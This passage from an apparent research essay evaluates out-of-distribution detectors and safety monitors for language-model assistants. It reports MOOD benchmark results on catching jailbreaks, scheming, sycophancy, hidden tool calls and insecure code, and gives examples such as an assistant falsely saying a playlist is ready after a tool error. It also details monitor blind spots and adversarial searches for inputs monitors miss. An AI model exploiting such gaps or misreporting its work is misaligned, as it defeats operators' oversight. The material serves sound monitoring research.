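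Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) report results in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that seem to support this more hopeful view. They used small photographs in ten classes as the reference and scored several families of OOD images, including butterflies, handwritten digits, and reference photographs that had been flipped or subtly altered to fool a classifier. The OOD families' scores overlapped heavily with each other, but each family's scores were separate from those of the reference. Different detectors also ranked the families similarly, with the flipped and altered photographs closest to the reference and the butterflies and digits furthest from it.

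Jaziri and colleagues regard the overlap as a defect, because an operator might want to repair a corrupted image but add a new kind of animal to the training data. The overlap also gives some support to the idea of a general out-of-distribution property, because one number rises for several unrelated kinds of change.

However, a distance would produce this overlap even if the families had nothing in common except being far from the reference. In the worked example, the Mahalanobis distance ignores the direction of a shift, so it can't distinguish two families that are equally far from the reference but at right angles to each other. Being far from the reference is a real property and useful to detect, but it gives no reason to expect that a probe trained on butterflies would detect digits.

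Better features may make this shared property easier to measure. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two reference-only detectors on 59 pairings of a pretrained network with a detection task. One measured the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean. The other used a small diffusion model, trained on the reference activations, to estimate how typical a new activation's immediate neighbourhood is. With weaker networks, which detector did better depended on the dataset. With the strongest image and language networks, both detectors did well and scored almost the same.

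We would expect this if large networks place unfamiliar inputs clearly outside the reference data, where any sensible measure will detect them. The diffusion detector reached an AUROC of 0.943, without labels or fine-tuning, in a difficult test where the reference data were photographs in a hundred classes and the OOD inputs were photographs in ten other classes. However, the networks were pretrained on enormous amounts of varied data, probably including many images and texts like the OOD ones. They may separate these inputs well because their pretraining covered both kinds, and a shift that is also new to the network could be much harder to detect.

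The choice of detector still matters a great deal for ordinary image classifiers. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The eight OOD test sets included unfamiliar objects, handwritten digits and synthetic images. No detector was best throughout, and the detectors' performance depended on how the network had been trained.

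More accurate classifiers weren't reliably better for detection either. Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network. Above that, it declined slightly on average, with a correlation of −0.08. The decline was pronounced for some detectors, including two that modify the network's activations, and negligible for others. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that bring reference and OOD images closer together in the network's features.

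In this experiment, the reference data and the OOD images stayed the same, so the images were equally OOD for every network. Changing only the training method changed which detector worked best. The detectors' scores therefore describe how a particular network represents an image, and can only indirectly measure where the image came from.

### Detectors that use only reference data

A reference-only detector isn't trained on any shift families, so withholding one changes nothing and its seen-to-held-out gap is exactly zero, provided the builder hasn't tuned it on OOD data. But the gap doesn't measure how well the detector works, since a detector that assigns scores at random also has a gap of zero.

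Reference-only detectors also favour some families over others. Li and colleagues illustrate this with reference inputs that follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs that follow N(2, 1). A detector models the reference as N(μ, 1) and flags inputs with low density. The accurate model has μ = 0, but detection is best when μ is an enormous negative number. The AUROCs are easy to work out, and a family on the other side of the reference can be added for comparison:

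| Model of the reference | AUROC, OOD inputs centred on 2 | AUROC, OOD inputs centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, μ = 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Badly wrong, μ far below zero | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Li and colleagues take the example to show that modelling the reference well and detecting OOD inputs are different goals. With the added column, the accurate model looks better. The wrong model does better on one family because it has become specialised to detect that family, which also makes it fail on the opposite one.

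But accurate models don't always have this advantage on real data. Li and colleagues applied a Mahalanobis-style model to features from an ImageNet network and gradually replaced its fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As the model's fit to the reference data worsened, detection steadily improved. Giving extra weight to directions in which the reference data varies little means choosing to look for certain shifts, and that choice evidently hurt detection here.

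### Reference-only detectors on language-model failures

MOOD has the most relevant test for monitors, with seven withheld kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues add a reference-only score to a guard model's score to try to catch unfamiliar failures that the guard model doesn't recognise as unsafe.

The table shows the share of conversations that each monitor flags when the guard model is built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each monitor's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

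| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
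| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard model alone, 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance added, and 45.7% with perplexity added as well. These averages include an eighth set of unsafe conversations, similar to those in training, on which all three monitors catch about 91%. Over the seven withheld failures alone, the averages drop to 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%, though the gains over the guard model are about the same.

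Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 60% of what the Mahalanobis distance adds. The gain also depends on the threshold and the model. In a separate comparison, the distance added 12.2 points to average recall at 2% false positives but only 1.2 points at 0.5%. Adding both scores to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard model gave slightly higher recall than a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone, but adding them to the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, raised average recall by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that this Gemma model was poorly trained, because they used the same settings for every size.

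Perplexity helps with sycophancy but not with tool use. Feng and colleagues average it over all the tokens in a conversation, which dilutes the signal, as with the probes on long messages described earlier. Extravagant praise contains many surprising tokens, whereas a deceptive tool call adds only a few to a long conversation.

Some cases may have hardly any surprising tokens to average. In one of the benchmark's conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. That reply would normally follow such a request, and it is wrong only because of the error.

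The Mahalanobis distance avoids the averaging, since Feng and colleagues compute it from the activations at the last token. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised recall on jailbreaks from the guard model's 32.0% to 54.2%, but recall on insecure code only from 0% to 3.2%. They report that the distance helps most on the failures whose activations lie furthest from those of familiar conversations, such as insecure code, but they measure the improvement relative to the guard model's recall, so any increase from zero is infinite.

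### Swahili and insecure code

With the Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flags 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations and 1.8% of conversations in which the assistant writes insecure code. A person reviewing the logs would consider the insecure code more important, and might well find it more surprising. In a typical example, the user asks for help with an app that tracks car repairs, and the assistant writes code that pastes part of a web address straight into a database command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. That line would stand out to a programmer, but it is a small part of a conversation whose activations are otherwise unremarkable, whereas Swahili changes nearly every token.

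Feng and colleagues suggest why different failures can look familiar in a guard model's activations. Training teaches the model to separate safe from unsafe conversations of the kinds it sees, and the model can discard distinctions that don't help with this. If none of the training conversations required it to distinguish secure code from insecure code, the two may have nearly the same activations.

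Both percentages come from the sum of the guard score and the distance, which complicates the comparison. An unusual conversation can go unflagged if the guard model scores it as very safe, and this may partly explain the low figure for insecure code. The Swahili false alarms must come from the distance, because the guard model alone flags none of the Swahili conversations.

When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the false-alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. It may seem strange that 20 conversations can have such an effect in a large dataset. But if Swahili moves activations a long way in one shared direction, a few examples noticeably increase the variance in that direction. If m examples at a squared distance D from the mean join n reference examples, the squared distance falls to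 about

D / (1 + (m/n) × D)

In an invented example with 40,000 reference conversations, adding 20 Swahili conversations reduces a squared distance of 10,000 to about 1,700. The correction works so well because Swahili conversations resemble each other in the features the detector uses.

This repair takes an operator little work. Suppose an assistant handles a million messages a day and 1% of them are in Swahili. The repair would cut the monitor's false alarms on those messages from 9,840 a day to 760. But someone first has to notice the alarms, read some of the conversations and confirm that they are harmless.

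The repair also changes the detector's reference distribution, which now partly covers Swahili. The 7.6% false-alarm rate is therefore for a familiar kind of input, and it is still well above the 1% target. The experiment doesn't show that the detector ignores harmless novelty in general. Conversations in Yoruba or Thai might set off as many false alarms as Swahili did before the repair, and each language might need its own examples.

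More seriously, the experiment includes no harmful conversations in Swahili. Before the repair, the monitor would probably have flagged nearly all of them because they were in Swahili. After the repair, catching them depends mostly on the guard model, whose training data contain almost no Swahili. The unchanged average recall doesn't show that the monitor would still catch them, because it was measured on the original test sets and not on Swahili versions of the same failures. Testing this would only require translating the failures as well as the harmless conversations.

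Program code provides another comparison between an obvious shift and a subtle one. As mentioned earlier, *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* found that a change of programming language was far easier to detect than a change over time. That is true of the best score for each shift, but the individual scores tell a more complicated story. These are the AUROCs for models that generate code:

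| Score | Change of language | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct output | 0.993 | 0.532 |
| Uncertainty about each token | 0.847 | 0.519 |
| Distance between activations | 0.684 | 0.676 |

Even for code, how obvious a shift is depends on the score used to detect it. Measured by distance, the language shift and the time shift are about equally hard to detect. The near-perfect result on the language shift comes from a likelihood that can be computed only if the correct output is known, so a live monitor couldn't use it. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of time, because the language shift comes from translating between Java and C#, while the time shift comes from writing Python for changed software libraries.

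### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Flagging Swahili is correct for an OOD detector with an English reference, but it is a false alarm for a monitor meant to catch misbehaviour. Failing to flag insecure code is a mistake for both. Adding an OOD score to a guard model helps only if the failures the guard model misses look unusual and not too many harmless conversations do.

Many harmful conversations look ordinary. In one example from MOOD's "controlling" set, a user asks how to return a purchase without a receipt, and the assistant recommends lying to the staff and making a scene. Both the question and the style of the answer are mundane. The guard model does well on this set because the advice resembles harm in its training data, and the OOD scores add only a few points.

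The detectability of a shift also doesn't indicate how much it harms a model's accuracy. Film-review classifiers were slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on film reviews, although Yelp reviews are easy to detect as OOD. In the code-model study, changes to the syntactic structure of programs lowered accuracy on one Python classification task by 12.6 to 15.7 points, yet none of the nine detectors tested on classification tasks averaged an AUROC above 0.59 for such changes. On another Python task, changes of the same type raised accuracy by one or two points. An operator who wants to know when a model is likely to make mistakes may therefore do better with a detector of mistakes than with a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

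Feng and colleagues also tried a score more closely related to harm. They gave a language model a set of rules for good behaviour and asked how certain it was that each conversation followed them. Adding this uncertainty to the guard model raised average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%, less than half the gain from the Mahalanobis distance. It flagged only 1.1% of the harmless Swahili conversations. Its recall on hidden tool calls was slightly higher than the distance's, at 9.7% against 8.5%, but it caught only 0.2% of the insecure code.

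## What each score entitles a reader to conclude

Suppose the company behind the English-speaking assistant reads that its new monitor, trained on Python, has an AUROC of 0.99 on new Python files. The company might conclude that the monitor will catch unfamiliar inputs. That argument has five premises, and the score supports only one of them:

| | Premise | Seen-shift test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
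| 1 | The monitor ranks new Python files above English messages | Supports it | Doesn't test it |
| 2 | It does so because the files are unlike the reference data, not because they are Python | No support | Partial support |
| 3 | It also ranks other families above English messages | No support | Supports it for the withheld families |
| 4 | The unfamiliar inputs that arrive later will come from families it ranks this way | No support | No support |
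| 5 | A threshold fixed in advance will flag most of those inputs and few harmless ones | No support from an AUROC | No support from an AUROC |

A held-out test only partly supports the second premise, because all the families in a test can share a surface feature, as the image sets with black frames did.

A company with good held-out scores has a shorter argument to make, but it still has gaps:

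1. The monitor ranks each withheld family above the reference data. The test shows this.
2. The withheld families had no influence on the monitor. An audit for leaks can support this.
3. Future shifts will resemble the withheld families. The test can't show this.
4. The threshold will work on live traffic. Only live traffic, or something very like it, can show this.

The third premise usually goes unstated. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they pool past trials to predict the result of a new one. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* notes that such a prediction applies only if the new study is "sufficiently similar" to the old ones. A monitor that passed on Python, Swahili, typos and legal prose may also detect Thai, but those scores are little evidence that it will detect plain English about events after the reference sample was collected.

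An operator can gather some evidence for this premise by checking, each time a new kind of input appears in the logs, whether the monitor in use at the time flagged the first examples. The operator has to find these inputs by other means, such as user complaints or random samples, because a list of past alarms would leave out the ones the monitor missed.

### From ranking to alarms

Thresholds often fail on new traffic, even for normal inputs. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. One of the detectors then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

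A change of task can also make a false-alarm threshold less reliable. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests probes that predict when a robot will fail. One common way of setting the threshold kept false alarms within the target in 57% to 71% of runs on seen tasks, but in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks. The paper favours a method that gives a threshold only when the data can support one.

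*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that uses an AI agent's activations to predict whether the agent will carry out an attacker's instructions. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once.

Gao distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that a probe can read the property from the activations. A stronger one is that the probe adds something to a good baseline with the same information. The strongest is that its alarms work at a fixed threshold, with a known rate of false alarms. None of the four monitoring problems Gao studied supported the strongest claim, and two supported only the weakest.

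### What seen-shift tests are good for

A seen-shift test is appropriate when the shift is known and recurs. If the company wants to send Python questions to a specialised coding model, it needs a Python detector, and it doesn't matter if that detector doesn't flag Swahili. The test files should still come from several sources, so that the detector can't score well just by picking up on a shared licence header.

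Seen-shift tests are also useful for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. A new version of the assistant has different activations, so an old probe may no longer fit them. Running the probe on the same Python files before and after the update would reveal this within minutes. A held-out rotation would be slower and noisier, and it isn't needed to check whether the probe still does what it did before.

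A third use of the seen score is to check whether the activations contain a usable signal. If a probe trained on plenty of legal prose can't detect new legal prose, a similar probe trained on other families is very unlikely to do better, so a family's seen score is a rough upper bound on its held-out score. The bound should come from a probe trained on that family alone, because training on many families can lower the seen score, as in the earlier worked example. If the bound is low, the builder should try another layer or another kind of detector before collecting more families.

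A high bound means that the model's activations contain the information, but it doesn't mean that they contain information the input text lacks. Gao points out that the activations are computed from the text, so an ideal detector with access to the text could do at least as well. Probes may still need less compute or training data.

### Why the family is the unit of evidence

A test with 1,000 Python files measures a detector's performance on Python very precisely. Another 9,000 Python files would make that measurement more precise, but they would not measure its performance on Swahili. The sample size for a claim about unfamiliar families is therefore the number of families tested.

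Counting related measurements as independent ones is an old statistical mistake called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for its cost. If each group contains n measurements with correlation ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent measurements by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

With five families of 1,000 inputs each and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is about 101, so the 5,000 inputs give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

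The effect is large in real benchmarks too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error. Miller advises researchers to report the number of groups as well as the number of questions. Even the corrected standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and few tests of detectors have that many families.

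Suppose a monitor's AUROCs on five withheld families are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50. The mean is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.198. The usual 95% interval for the mean, based on the t distribution, is

0.76 ± 2.78 × 0.198 / √5 = 0.76 ± 0.25

or from 0.51 to 1.01. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the normal approximation behind the interval is clearly poor here. But it gives the right impression, which is that five families leave the average very uncertain. Testing more inputs from the same five families would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the variation is between families.

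The operator also cares more about the result on the next family than about the average. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives a formula for predicting a single new result, which adds the spread between groups to the uncertainty in the mean. Here the formula gives 0.76 ± 0.69, a range that excludes almost no possible score.

A simpler calculation avoids the normal approximation. If the next family comes from the same source as the first five, each of the six is equally likely to have the lowest score, so there is a one in six chance that the new family scores below 0.50. A tester would need 59 families to be 95% confident that at most 5% of families score below the worst one tested. If more than 5% did, the chance of missing them all in 59 random draws would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With five families, the tester can be 95% confident only that at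 most 45% of families score below the worst one tested.

All these calculations assume that the tested families are a random sample of the families that might turn up. But testers choose families they can think of and have data for, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

A confidence interval computed over inputs can be misleading. Fomin reports a pooled AUROC of 0.912 for malicious prompts from withheld datasets, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The interval is narrow because it was computed over about 105,000 prompts, and it doesn't reflect the variation between datasets. Accuracy on single datasets ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly.

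The two kinds of interval are easiest to compare for accuracy. If the prompts were independent, the average accuracy of 81.8% would have a margin of about 0.2 points. If the 17 datasets are treated as the sample, their mean is 80.6%, with a margin of about 8.4 points. The narrow interval is a reasonable estimate of how the probes would do on new prompts from the same 17 datasets. Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty for an eighteenth dataset, because it covers the error in the mean but not how much accuracy varies between datasets.

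### What a report should contain

A reader needs at least six things to judge a claim that a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs:

- The held-out score of every family, next to its seen score and the number of inputs.
- The name and score of the worst family.
- Each family's recall at a threshold set on reference data alone.
- The false-alarm rate on harmless inputs that are unusual.
- The score of a baseline that uses only surface features, on the same tests.
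- How the tester chose the families, what counted as one family, and whether those decisions came before the results.

An average can hide the fact that a detector improved on one family and got worse on others. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example attacks that one detector uses for comparison and found that better coverage of one family of jailbreaks could reduce coverage of others. A builder who reports only the average might present such a change as a small improvement.

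Gao calculates that certifying a threshold for 5% false alarms with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent normal cases, by the same arithmetic as for the families above. Certifying one for 1% false alarms requires 299. The report should specify what the false-alarm rate counts, such as steps or whole tasks. If a monitor checks ten independent steps of a task with a 5% false-alarm rate at each, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of harmless tasks.

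Including unusual but harmless inputs in a test can completely change how well a detector appears to work. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexity matched that of fluent jailbreaks, taking half of them from a multilingual set of questions. Perplexity over the whole prompt then had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on all six models. This result follows from the matching, but it still shows that a perplexity detector can look good on attacks merely because the harmless prompts in the test are all ordinary.

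With (invented) results for the running example, the central table of such a report might look like this:

| Family | Seen AUROC | Held-out AUROC | Held-out recall at 1% false positives | Held-out AUROC of surface baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.55 |
| Python | 0.99 | 0.93 | 41% | 0.92 |
| Typos | 0.85 | 0.62 | 3% | 0.52 |
| Legal prose | 0.65 | 0.55 | 2% | 0.54 |

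The Swahili score is the best evidence that the monitor has learned something general, since the baseline fails on Swahili. The Python score is much weaker evidence because the baseline does almost as well. The gap between seen and held-out scores is largest for typos, so the activations contain a signal that the monitor didn't learn to use from the other families. For legal prose, even the seen score is low, so more training families probably wouldn't help.

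From the full table, the company could conclude that the monitor catches about half of the messages in at least one unfamiliar language, and that it shouldn't rely on the monitor for subtler changes in English. The company couldn't draw either conclusion from the average held-out AUROC of 0.76 alone.

### Are held-out tests too pessimistic?

Held-out scores could underestimate how well the detector will perform in use, because some future inputs will come from shift families it was trained on, and those are easier to detect. The scores should also be slightly low because the final detector is trained on one more family than the tested one.

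Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used heart recordings from five sources to test how well cross-validation predicts a classifier's performance at a new hospital. They set one source aside as the new hospital and made the predictions from the other four. Random splits of the four sources overestimated the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the type of classifier. Withholding one of the four at a time gave average errors between −0.03 and 0.004.

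The held-out estimates were about right on average, with little of the expected pessimistic bias. Individual estimates were much less reliable. For one neural network, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.14, as expected with so few sources.

That experiment always tested on a new source. If the monitor will mostly encounter familiar families, a held-out score understates its performance. Map-makers have debated the same problem. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated forest mapping and found that withholding whole blocks of land gave overly pessimistic results when the training points covered the map evenly. Random splits were misleading when the model had to predict an entirely new region. They recommend choosing the split to match the intended use.

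For a monitor, this means weighting the two scores by how often each kind of input appears. In the earlier worked example, the probe caught 95% of Python files and 6% of a slightly related family. If four in five unusual inputs are Python and the rest are from the related family, it catches 77% overall. An operator who knows the traffic can reasonably quote that figure. But nobody knows the weights for families that haven't appeared yet, so a company that bought the monitor for protection against surprises should judge it by the 6%.

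### Where one family ends

A held-out score also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between families, and the usual danger is that the test is too easy. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of a withheld group of materials. In 85% of the tests that withheld every compound of one chemical element, the best model still explained over 95% of the variation.

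Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. For example, removing all cubic crystals left slightly distorted versions of the same structures in the training set. The models did badly on a few elements, such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose chemistry differs more from the rest. A count of successful tests would therefore have greatly overstated how well the models extrapolate.

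In Fomin's comparison, withholding whole categories instead of single datasets lowered average accuracy by only 2.6 points, despite the large fall for harmful requests. If a tester reports scores for both narrow and wide families, readers can see which results depend on how broadly the families are defined. Fomin also suggests checking how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart. This check finds datasets that are nearly the same, but easy separation doesn't prove that two datasets depart from the reference in different ways.

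### Searching for inputs that the detector misses

Held-out tests don't measure how well a monitor resists adversaries, who look for inputs that it misses. Fomin says that a small gap between the two tests doesn't show such resistance. The withheld datasets were fixed before the probe existed, whereas an attacker can try one message after another and keep those the probe misses. Even without an attacker, a fixed list of datasets covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

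Researchers can also search for failures automatically. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) did so in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, testing detectors whose reference data were small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image generator on photographs of house numbers, a standard OOD set. The generator turns a list of 64 numbers into a new picture of a house number.

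The search starts from a random list and makes small random changes to it. It always accepts a change that makes the detector score the picture as more normal, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the picture that the detector scored as most normal. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches for each detector and calculated the AUROC on the resulting pictures. They also ran searches that changed only the colours of existing house numbers.

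| Detector | Ordinary test | Worst colour changes | Worst generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

The detectors score almost the same on the ordinary test but differ under the search. The Mahalanobis detector, which had been tuned on other house numbers, confidently accepted pictures in pink or cyan. CSI resisted the colour changes well, probably because its training included similar ones. The AUROC of 0.169 was measured on pictures that were each the worst that a long search could find, so it doesn't mean that the detector would do worse than guessing on typical house numbers.

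Outlier exposure and CSI each detected the pictures that the other had missed. A saved collection of one detector's failures would therefore make a poor test for another, so a tester has to search for failures again with each new detector.

The search uses a generator that learned from house numbers, so it can find unusual house numbers but not an unforeseen family of shifts. It searches one family thoroughly, while a held-out rotation checks a few points in several families. In the running example, a language model could rewrite Swahili messages until the monitor accepted them. Someone would need to check that the rewritten messages were still Swahili, because if they had drifted into ordinary English, the monitor would be right to accept them and the search would wrongly count those decisions as failures.

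Generators have improved greatly since 2022, but later work has often used them to train detectors rather than to test them. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025), for example, uses a diffusion model to create unfamiliar objects as training outliers for a system that locates objects in images. If a tester then used the same generator to search for that system's failures, the generated objects would be a seen shift.
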